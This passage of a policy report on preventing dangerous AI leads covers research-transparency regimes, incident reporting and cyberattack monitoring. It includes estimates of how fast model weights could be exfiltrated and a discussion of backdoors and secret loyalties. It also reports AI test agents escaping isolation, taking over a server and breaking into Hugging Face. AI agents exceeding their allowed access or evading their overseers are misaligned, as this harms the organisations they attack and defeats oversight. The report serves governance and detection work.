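So a lead big enough to threaten everyone else also allows a careful leader to slow down. Bostrom tentatively concluded that publishing science and code would probably increase the risk of a permanent catastrophe. He liked that openness would make a small group less likely to gain control of the future. But he feared that a world of many independent powers would be unable to stop the spread of, say, a cheap engineered organism that nobody could defend against.

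Openness does not always put small groups at a disadvantage either. In a footnote, Bostrom sketches a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. In it, building an AI takes *k* key ideas, and each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of *r* per year. A group of *n* researchers then has a probability of 1 − exp(−*rny*) of finding a given idea within *y* years, and its probability of finding all *k* ideas is that number raised to the power of *k*.

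Suppose *ry* is 0.1. A lone researcher then has a 9.5% chance of finding any one idea, and a team of ten has a 63% chance. If development is closed and each must find three ideas unaided, the team is about 290 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If others have published two of the three, the team is less than seven times as likely to succeed.

Openness helps small groups most when chips are plentiful and one last idea is missing, but when chips are scarce it helps whoever owns the most of them, usually large companies and states. Bostrom did not know whether a shortage of chips or of ideas would matter more, so he could not say whether openness would strengthen or weaken those who already hold power.

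He was more confident about other kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, as long as it did not reveal too much else. Openness about what AI can do, and how soon it might do more, would help a government see when and where to step in, but he accepted that it might also make a race more dangerous.

### What would leave the data centres

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project roadmap that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026, makes much more radical openness central. In Plan A, the course it recommends rather than predicts, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the means as slower research, more transparency from AI companies and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo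 named total research transparency as the plan's second principle, after buying time.

The team compared four arrangements for the data centres where developers train new models. Each had to let the American and Chinese governments check each other's use of compute, keep model weights safe from foreign states, and leave customers with access to advanced AI.

| Arrangement | What leaves the research data centres | Who sees the research | What stays secret |
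|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Code, results and answers to public queries, at a limited speed; weights go to the data centres that serve customers | Anyone | Weights, some training data and some training settings |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, the researchers themselves, and weights for serving customers | Researchers and auditors inside; the public may get redacted reports | Whatever the auditors redact and the researchers do not pass on |
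| Algorithmic security | Weights for serving customers | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages out | Nearly everything about how the models work |
| A halt to large-scale research | No new research, because there is none | Inspectors see the chips but not the algorithms | Methods that developers already had |

Total research transparency would split a research data centre's records into two databases. The closed one would hold the weights, some of the training data and other sensitive details, and no human, including the company's own staff, could look at it directly. The open one would hold the code, the instructions researchers give their AI systems and the reasoning those systems write down. Any outsider could request material from the open database, or have an AI search it and write a report.

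Members of the public could also buy computing time inside the data centre and run experiments on half-trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers. Companies would still own the buildings, but American and Chinese monitors would make sure the records were complete.

To stop anyone from smuggling out a model, the data centre could limit its outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. It would auction this capacity and put a copy of everything it sent into a free public database. Sending out 2 terabytes of model weights would take about 23 days at the full rate. A thief would have to buy all the capacity for that time and disguise the data so well that nobody studying the public copy recognised it. With only 1% of the capacity, the theft would take more than six years.

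If a thief could compress the weights to a quarter of their size, stealing them would take less than six days instead of 23. But the cap hardly slows the spread of ideas. A 20-page paper describing a new training method might take up 60 kilobytes, which could be sent out in well under a tenth of a second. The plan allows for this and assumes that the public will learn of almost all algorithms immediately.

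The cap also does not apply to the much faster connection that carries finished models to the data centres serving customers. Those data centres would accept any request but release only verified outputs from approved models, so the safety of the weights would depend on that check as well as on the cap. Intruders who got past the check could copy a model in less than 23 days.

Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded area but go home after work. They would probably be the main source of leaks, because they can memorise an algorithm. The auditors could vary how much they redacted from their reports. The arrangement would resemble total research transparency if they redacted little and algorithmic security if they redacted a lot.

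Algorithmic security would confine the researchers and auditors to the site and stop them from communicating with anyone outside. Even an auditor's report could leak secrets, since someone might hide data in its wording. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors almost completely. This is a serious weakness in a safeguard against dominance, because the few people who knew about a dangerous lead would have no way to tell anyone outside.

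A halt would ban research that needs a lot of computing power. Inspectors would count chips and visit buildings, but would not need access to anyone's algorithms. No project could use large-scale research to extend its lead, but a developer that already had much better models when the halt began would keep them.

### How much would leak

About 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security, according to the plan's estimates. Under a halt, there would be no new discoveries to leak. The first figure is below 100% because some progress is hard to copy even when nobody hides it. A paper can contain a new model design, but not a huge collection of training tasks or software fitted closely to particular chips.

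These numbers have very little support. The authors call them very rough best guesses, say they are not security experts, and invite security experts to make their own forecasts. They also don't say how long the leaks would take. If 47% of a discovery's value leaked within a week, the discoverer would gain little from it, but a leak that took three years might come too late to matter. The order of the three figures is plausible, since each arrangement closes a route that the previous one leaves open, but the gaps between them could be much larger or smaller.

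If the figures were right and leaks were immediate, then after a year the leader in the earlier example of secret and public ideas would be about 7.5 months ahead under total transparency, 16 months under filtered transparency and almost seven years under algorithmic security. This again assumes the follower discovers nothing itself.

If a secret project broke an agreement to slow down, a seven-year lead over it in ideas would protect everyone else. The same lead over a law-abiding company or country might let the leader overpower it. Members of the agreement could keep their algorithms secret to stay far ahead of any cheat, but unless they shared their discoveries with one another, this would risk letting one member get far ahead of the rest.

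The plan relies partly on hardware to avoid this problem. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and around half of them are used for AI research. The covert project therefore has about one chip for every 200 in open research. Even with most of the published ideas, it would progress slowly if experiments and training still needed large amounts of compute.

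Under Plan A, the two governments would also restrict the discovery of new algorithms and let most progress come from larger training runs, because an algorithm that nobody has discovered cannot leak. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about how covert projects would fare and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### Private advantage and public knowledge

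The authors think the choice among the arrangements depends mainly on whether covert projects or bad regulation is the greater worry. They worry more about bad regulation, so they recommend publishing. If the evidence is shared with officials but not published, officials can get advice only from the few experts who also have access, most of whom work for the companies being regulated. Rival companies could check one another, but all of them might oppose limits on the industry as a whole.

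*Total research transparency would be nice*, a Planned Obsolescence post by a METR employee who helped prepare its report on internal models, describes a more limited form of disclosure. METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes. It could ask whether models reasoned in a form that people cannot read, and all four participating companies said they did not use such designs. But it could not make open-ended requests, such as for a detailed description of the training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could remove anything before publication.

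For months, only a small group at METR could discuss everything that went into the report. A friend of the author compared the process to checking a building's security without seeing the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. Regulators looking for a dangerous lead would have the same difficulty. A fixed questionnaire might miss kinds of advantage that its writers hadn't thought of.

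Publication would also make it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to its developer or a particular politician. Such a model could help a company gain power without a visible lead. Governments and armies might depend on it, believing that it obeyed them, and discover only in a crisis that it did not. Under total research transparency, outsiders could search the published record of each training step for evidence of a hidden loyalty. However, some training data would remain in the closed database, and a developer could try to hide the examples that instilled the loyalty there. The monitors would therefore need a way to examine data that no person may read.

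Disclosure would affect dominance most by weakening the incentive to race, since a company that had to publish its discoveries at once would gain less from them. The plan applies this argument to models that reason in a form people can't read, which many researchers consider dangerous because no one could check what a model was thinking. Each company has a reason to develop such models in case a rival does so first. If companies could see each other's research, each would know that no rival was trying and would have little to gain from trying itself.

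Bostrom had also considered that companies might spend less on research if they could not profit from their ideas. He saw this as a possible drawback of forced openness because it could delay the benefits of AI. In a plan meant to slow AI down, it would be an advantage. But he pointed out that copying an idea takes time and effort, so its inventor can still profit for a while after publishing it. Forced openness would therefore weaken the incentive to race but not remove it.

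Bostrom's warning that openness makes a race closer is compatible with the plan's claim that openness calms it, because they assume different circumstances. Bostrom considered developers who publish but can otherwise go as fast as they like. In *AI 2040*, the two governments also limit everyone's speed, so a leader can pause without losing its place. Without such an agreement, publishing might produce the crowded race that Bostrom feared.

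An agreement could also collapse after years of publication. One reader of the plan worried that by then the number of companies capable of building superintelligence would have grown from one or two to dozens. The governments could stop publishing new research, but the research they had already published would remain available. A single project would be less likely to dominate than before, but somebody might be much more likely to build an unsafe system.

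In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, another reader proposed the opposite policy of confining advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearance. Chinese officials and scientists would always be present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. The reader expected open research to produce a learning algorithm so efficient that it could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, which would make limits on huge data centres useless.

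Whether this fear is reasonable depends on how much algorithmic progress requires large amounts of compute. Another participant in the discussion estimated the share at about 90% and thought small laboratories were unlikely to find a way around the requirement. That estimate is no better supported than the leak estimates. If it is too high, the case for publishing is much weaker, because covert projects and small groups could use the published ideas without many chips.

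One of the plan's authors answered that restricting researchers' speech would probably make the public worse at judging the risks of AI, but was open to stricter rules if someone could reduce that harm. A further reply described a danger of sharing secrets between only two governments. If only American and Chinese officials learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each government could run it in secret and hope that the other did not notice. Sharing secrets only between rivals may therefore prevent one project from dominating the other while leaving both able to dominate everyone else.

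Total research transparency could have two further drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, such as tests of how often their models misbehave, because they could not keep the results private. They might instead do research that makes them look responsible. Filtered transparency would discourage potentially embarrassing research less, because only auditors and a limited number of other people would see the results.

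The other drawback is political. The leading companies would lose an advantage over their competitors, and much of the US executive branch would object to showing research to a geopolitical rival. Planned Obsolescence accepts that the proposal would essentially wipe out the companies' extremely valuable intellectual property and erase a large part of the US lead over China. It expects that a more limited regime based on outside audits will have to suffice. The proposal would do the most to shrink large leads, so the projects that hold them would have the strongest reasons to resist it.

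### What developers could disclose without giving away their methods

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* found widespread secrecy in the industry and identified areas where developers could disclose more, including how they acquire data, how they test models before release, and what effects the models have afterwards. It also recommended legal protection for whistleblowers and for outsiders who test models. Much of this would create little security risk, since competitors can't learn how to build a better model from a test result or an account of harm to users.

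The same is true of most figures that would help to detect automated research. A developer that reports how much of its inference it uses internally reveals a business secret, but not an algorithm. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that existing evidence is not good enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that well-designed transparency could improve that evidence.

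Even a bare number can sometimes help competitors. If a company reported that it now needed only a tenth of the compute to reach a given level of performance, its rivals would learn that a large saving was possible and might look harder for it. Confidential or delayed reporting, as Charnock and colleagues propose, would reduce this risk.

Developers could also disclose some kinds of research more openly than others. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that developers share no standard for deciding when to release models whose weights anyone can download, and proposes levels of openness based on a careful assessment of each model's risks. A regulator could extend this to algorithms and require companies to publish methods for detecting hidden loyalties while keeping secret those that greatly reduce training compute. But many methods are useful for both safety and capabilities, and the company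 that knows a method best has an incentive to call it too dangerous to publish.

Disclosing only capabilities and compute would not shrink a lead, but it is cheaper and much easier to adopt than total research transparency. It is also a good place to start, because a regulator can widen a narrow regime later but nobody can take back a published algorithm. Waiting is risky, though, because if automated research quickly extended one project's lead, the project might be powerful enough to refuse by the time officials decided to require publication.

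## What monitoring cyberattacks can reveal about an AI project

Unlike its own reports, the records of organisations that a developer's AI systems attack are outside the developer's control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and recognised the intruders as AI agents without OpenAI's help, but could not tell whose they were. OpenAI worked that out a week after the attack ended. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the attacking.

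Monitoring cyberattacks can turn up evidence of a hidden model. It is much less certain that monitoring would expose a project that was trying to hide, because in this case the developer investigated its own systems and reported what it found.

### What an attack may show

Theft from the leading project can end its lead without outsiders noticing. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a security researcher at RAND, explained that model weights are the main target because they combine the results of costly chips, data and methods. He cited estimates that training GPT-4 cost $78 million and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text). A thief can also run the model without the developer's monitoring and train it to stop refusing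 requests.

Nevo thought stolen weights might put a thief years ahead of where it would otherwise be. The theft makes the original leader less able to dominate, but officials who don't know about it will watch the wrong project. If the thief has more chips than the leader, it may even overtake it. But the weights alone only bring the thief to the leader's position on the day of the theft. To keep up afterwards, the thief also needs the leader's algorithmic secrets or a way to continue stealing.

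Some theft will never look like a cyberattack. Nevo imagined a company that gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each one's honesty. The chance that all 50 are honest is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

An attack by the leading project on its rivals is more alarming, since it is evidence of intent as well as ability. Theft adds the rivals' discoveries to the leader's own, and sabotage slows the rivals down. In the earlier example of secret and public ideas, a leader 190 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 900 a year has a lead of 2.5 months. If sabotage halves the follower's progress, the lead doubles to five months, even though the leader has discovered nothing new.

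Victims would notice some kinds of attack more easily than others. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it secretly serve the attacker. They expect ordinary performance tests to catch sabotage fairly easily. Subversion is harder to find because the model can work normally until some trigger appears. They cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. They think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at current capability levels, but find it plausible once AI becomes central to weapons.

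An attack may also show more skill than any known model has, which suggests that somebody has a better one. Withers (2025) notes in *Tipping the Scales* that sophisticated cyberattacks have needed months of planning and thousands of hours of labour. Suppose 12 organisations suffer such attacks in one week, and each attack would take human experts 2,000 hours. Doing all that work within the week would take 600 people working 40 hours each. Few organisations have that many skilled hackers, so AI becomes the likelier explanation.

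A large number of victims doesn't by itself show that an AI carried out the attacks, because people can also attack many targets if they have enough time. In the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers had about 14 months and singled out more than 200 organisations. According to Nevo, a person controlled every one of those intrusions by hand.

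Evidence of a hidden hacking ability matters for dominance in two ways. A model that is far ahead at hacking may also be far ahead at programming, as Claude Mythos Preview was, and so may be able to speed up AI research. Hacking might also be enough on its own to overpower a rival.

Agents that attack without permission, like those at OpenAI, reveal the same skill but less about anyone's plans. A developer that cannot control its agents would struggle to conquer anyone with them, though it could still cause a disaster. But its leaders could use the same model deliberately once they had it under control. A developer could also pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Investigators would need the agents' instructions and written reasoning to tell the difference, and only the developer has those.

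### From a victim's records to a public warning

Monitoring begins with records that no single organisation holds in full. A developer can log everything its models read and write. Cloud providers, which rent out computers and storage, can see which customer's account sent traffic and when. The victim sees what the intruder did inside its network.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted system first flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers. An agency that monitored attacks would also need its own capable model, both to keep such safeguards from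 blocking its work and to avoid sending evidence about a developer to that developer or a competitor.

The next step is to compare cases, since each organisation sees only part of an attack. On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Neither company realised that OpenAI's agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the companies found the connection three days later. While investigating a separate alert, OpenAI discovered Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the intruder had taken them. The name of an OpenAI server and an account at a third company also appeared in both investigations.

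An agency that held both companies' records might have found these matches sooner. Banerjee and Aarne propose a similar US centre where frontier developers and national security agencies would share information about threats.

Investigators attribute an attack in stages. They may first identify the accounts and machines used, then the AI model, then the organisation that ran it, and finally whether anyone there ordered the attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists the difficulty of quick or exact attribution among the features that characterise cyber conflict. States have networks designed to let them deny responsibility, and criminal groups sometimes include state hackers working in their spare time.

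AI makes attribution harder because many people can use the same model. An attacker might have rented, downloaded or stolen it, so identifying the model does not identify the attacker. Analysts can compare an attack with the behavior of models they have used, but not with that of a model nobody outside its developer has seen. Hugging Face suggested in its first announcement that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight model, but the main model involved was neither.

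Investigators must then decide whom to notify and when. Hugging Face told law enforcement as well as the public. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* repeats a Reuters report, based on people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed what its agent had done only after someone had notified the FBI. If investigators suspect a project of hiding a dangerous lead, telling it early may give it time to destroy evidence, but waiting may leave its agents free to attack somebody else.

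Publishing an account of an attack warns everyone, but early accounts contain mistakes. Hugging Face published its first notice within days and was open about what it did not know. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the corrections that followed. On 30 July, for instance, Hugging Face clarified that the team behind ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's agents were taking, had no part in OpenAI's use of it. A similar mistake about a state or a leading developer could start the race that disclosure is meant to prevent. It would be safer to publish the facts of an attack quickly and name a culprit only when the evidence is strong.

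### Cyber ranges and the limits of known models

Analysts need to know what known models can do before they can say that an attack is beyond all of them. AISI tests models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attack without harming anyone. Testers give each model a goal and a limited amount of compute, and record how much of a long attack it completes. If a real attacker does something that no known model can do in a comparable range, either people did much of the work or somebody has a better model.

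The baseline depends on the test conditions. A model tested with its safeguards on may score too low because it refuses to attack. Analysts might then mistake an attack by an ordinary open-weight model with its safeguards removed for evidence of a secret breakthrough. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

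Testing one agent at a time can also set the baseline too low. OpenAI's agents left one another messages and shared passwords, tools and discoveries, so together they could do more than one could alone. But a simulated network without alert defenders may be easier to move through than a real one, which would set the baseline too high.

Analysts must also compare each attack with the models available on the day it happened, because open-weight models are only months behind the leading models in cyber capabilities. An attack that only one unreleased model could carry out in July may be possible for anyone by the following winter, and would then reveal nothing about a hidden project.

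The baseline would be much more useful if developers let AISI test their internal models in confidence. AISI's analysts could then check whether any of those models was capable of an unexplained attack. If none was, that would point to a developer that was not taking part, a state programme, or a model that a participant had withheld from testing.

### What general laws on cyber incidents require

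Governments already collect reports of cyberattacks for other reasons. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would require many companies to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

These duties have not taken effect, because CISA must first issue a final rule. It published a draft in April 2024 and then missed several deadlines. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027.

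The draft rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) adds that they would have to keep records of reported incidents for two years and that CISA could issue subpoenas. Two years of records would cover a campaign like SolarWinds, but only if a victim notices and reports the attack.

The rule could also close the gap in California's AI law for thefts of model weights that have not yet caused harm. Under CIRCIA, a substantial loss of confidentiality is enough to require a report, according to National Law Review. A covered AI developer would therefore probably have to report stolen weights even if the thief had not yet used them.

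It is less clear whether a developer would have to report an attack by its own agents on its own computers. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal server. If a 72-hour deadline had applied from then, it would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. CISA would have had little time to act, but it would already have had OpenAI's report when Hugging Face's arrived.

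On 9 November 2026, CISA introduced a reporting form that uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' methods, so that analysts can connect incidents that look unrelated. Analysts searching for hidden AI projects would need to compare incidents in this way. For now, most organisations outside the federal government report to CISA voluntarily.

The European Union's NIS2 directive is already in force. It requires the organisations it covers to report significant incidents to national authorities or computer security response teams (WAM, *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems*, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Since 11 September 2026, a separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has also required manufacturers to report severe incidents and any flaws in their products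 that attackers are exploiting. They have 24 hours to report such a flaw (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

Europe struggles to combine reports of cyberattacks. InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026) summarises the latest assessment by the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found that the EU still lacks a shared, complete and timely picture of a cyber crisis. National response teams scored an average of only 54.76 out of 100 for maturity, and scores varied widely between countries. The system can still work quickly when an attack is obvious. After a wave of incidents on 1 and 2 November, several European bodies issued a joint warning by 5 November. An attack by a hidden AI project would probably be less obvious. The rules may also change, since the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states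 had agreed on a position on simplifying cyber reporting.

These laws all require victims to report what happened to them, while the AI laws set incident-reporting deadlines for developers. Neither kind of law makes anyone responsible for checking whether an unexplained attack came from an unknown model.

### Searching for a few cases among thousands

Even with perfect reporting, attacks by a hidden AI would be rare compared with ordinary crime and espionage. Suppose there are 10,000 serious incidents a year and a hidden AI causes five of them. A detector that catches 80% of those five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce four true alerts (0.8 × 5) and about 100 false ones (0.01 × 9,995), so fewer than 4% of its alerts would be true.

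These numbers are invented, and nobody has built or tested such a detector, but the calculation shows which improvements would matter most. In each row below, a hidden AI again causes five incidents and the detector catches four.

| Incidents a year | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 1% | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 4 | 10 | 29% |
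| 25,000 | 1% | 4 | 250 | 1.6% |

The number of reports in the last row is realistic, since CISA expected about 25,000 a year under the proposed CIRCIA rule, according to SecurityWeek. Collecting more reports of ordinary attacks does not help, because it adds false alarms without adding true alerts. Improving the detector would require better evidence about each attack, such as the speed of the intruder's actions or a comparison with AISI's baseline.

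A low share of true alerts is tolerable if each alert only starts an inquiry. In the first example, investigators would have two cases a week. If a closer look keeps 80% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, about three real cases and five mistaken ones remain a year, few enough to justify asking developers for records. If investigators publicly accused a developer based on the first alert alone, they would be wrong more than 96% of the time.

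Monitoring does not have to catch every attack. If one project carries out five attacks and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each, the chance of missing them all is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. But a project that successfully disguised one attack would probably disguise the others in the same way, so the detector might well miss all five. The detector also can't flag attacks that nobody reports. If victims notice and report only half of the attacks, the expected number of true alerts falls from four to two.

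### How real cases came to light

Recent cases show who tends to notice an attack by AI and how long it takes the public to hear about it. The table lists the agents' earlier break-in at OpenAI separately from the attack on Hugging Face.

| Case | When it happened | Who first noticed or reported it | When investigators identified the source | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | September 2025 | Anthropic, whose model the attackers used | By mid-November 2025 | 13 November 2025 |
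| Agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI server | From 26 June 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring, on 27 June | 27 June, when staff linked the activity to a hacking test | In detail on 5 August |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Intrusions by Anthropic's models during tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |

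*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a group used Claude to carry out most of an operation against about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The company detected the activity in mid-September and, over the next ten days, banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the operation about two months later.

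This case is encouraging about attackers who rent a model, because the developer can watch what they do with it. It is much less encouraging about hidden projects, because a state that runs its own model, or a stolen one, has no outside company watching its use. If the developer is itself the attacker, it has both the best records and the most reason to conceal them.

Anthropic also disclosed intrusions by its own models. An Anadolu Agency report, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), dates the misconfigured tests back to April, so three months or more may have passed before the public learned that the models had broken into real organisations. The announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which may have made it easier for Anthropic to disclose the intrusions or put pressure on it to do so.

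OpenAI had several chances to notice its problem earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), citing a conference talk by OpenAI staff, had reported that employees did not know about the exchange for months, but OpenAI's later report shows that some of them had seen part of it. After the alert of 27 June, the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July, another alert led them to discover that the agents had taken over the server, which they shut down and rebuilt. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

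The leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not understand at the time how important the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. From 26 May, 55 days passed before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, although it had most of the relevant records throughout. An outside agency with access to the same alerts might have done no better unless its staff knew what to look for.

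### What the delays mean for a project that wants to hide

The attack on Hugging Face was attributed in a week, which is short compared with the leads of several months between developers today. But OpenAI was not trying to hide. It kept the agents' files, followed up an alert and contacted the victim. The agents also carelessly left the name of an OpenAI server in the evidence, so Hugging Face might eventually have identified OpenAI on its own. A careful project would route its attacks through other people's machines and refuse to answer questions.

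The SolarWinds attack is a better guide to what determined attackers can achieve. Its victims included Microsoft, the Pentagon and a specialist cybersecurity firm, yet the attackers went undetected for about 14 months. In that time, algorithmic efficiency would improve 3.6-fold at the threefold yearly rate that Stix and colleagues assumed, and 13-fold at the ninefold rate. A warning that late might come after the decisive part of an intelligence explosion.

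The safest course for a hidden project is not to attack anyone. It can automate research without breaking into other companies, and if it is already ahead, they may have little worth stealing. It might begin deliberate attacks only when its leaders thought they could win, which is too late for monitoring to serve as an early warning. Theft from the project is more likely to come first, but a spy agency that succeeded would have its own reasons to keep the theft secret.

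A secretive project could still reveal itself by accident. Suppose its agents have a 10% chance each month of breaking into an outside organisation, and investigators have a 50% chance of then tracing them. The chance of exposure would be 5% a month, or about 26% over six months. Real accident rates are unknown, and a project whose staff had read about the Hugging Face attack would isolate its agents better. But more capable agents may find new ways to escape, and running thousands of them creates many chances for the isolation to fail.

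On these numbers, officials who thought there was a 10% chance that a hidden project existed should lower their estimate only to about 7.5% after six months without a traceable accident. An attack they could not explain would be far more informative, but they would still need information from inside the suspected developer to learn how large its lead was. In the United States, CISA could subpoena some records once the CIRCIA rule took effect, but a foreign state programme could ignore the subpoena.

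## Who would collect the information and who would check the collectors

Whoever receives developers' reports and records of cyberattacks will know more about the leading AI projects than anyone else outside them. If one body holds all this information, it could withhold a warning or use what it learns to take control of the leading project. The fifth premise, that the regime creates no greater danger than the one it guards against, therefore depends partly on who collects the information and who else can see it.

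The table compares the candidates as they stood in late 2026.

| Who | What they can see | Legal power | Conflict of interest | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | All its own records, but not its rivals' | Control over its own models | It reports on itself | The most expertise and compute |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever their contract allows | None beyond the contract | The company chooses them | A few people in each company |
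| Auditors | Records relevant to an agreed standard | None, unless a law requires the audit | The client usually pays | Few know frontier AI well |
| Rival companies | Public releases, the job market, attacks on themselves | They can sue | They gain if the leader has to slow down | Expert staff and comparable models |
| National AI institutes | Public models, and others by agreement | Usually none | Their government may want its own companies to lead | Skilled testers, limited compute |
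| European Commission | Documents and models it demands | Fines and orders to withdraw a model | It also wants AI investment | Few specialists compared with the companies |
| Cyber and intelligence agencies | Reports of attacks, and foreign projects through spying | Subpoenas in some cases | They want the best models themselves | Large, but mostly secret |
| Legislatures and courts | What they can compel others to produce | New laws, subpoenas and court orders | Party loyalty, in legislatures | Slow, with few technical staff |
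| Whistleblowers | Their own part of a project | Protection where a law grants it | Possible grievances or shares in the company | Individuals, often without documents |
| International bodies | What member states hand over | Only what states agree to | They depend on the states they watch | No standing inspectors for AI |

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to examine a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the same access as employees.

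On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the other signatories. The Accord is voluntary, so each company can decide how much access to give.

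Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had begun work. They have desks, company laptops and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these redactions publicly but may not reveal what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and some need its permission to publish.

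On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

OpenAI's terms are tighter. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

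In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but concludes that it does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A bigger limitation for detecting dominance is that the assessments focus on the models rather than on how OpenAI uses them. Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against OpenAI, Transluce will review the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour, and METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. A perfectly obedient model would pass all of these checks, even if OpenAI were using it to get far ahead of everyone else.

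### What METR found at Anthropic

Evaluators can also measure progress, as METR showed in a separate study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

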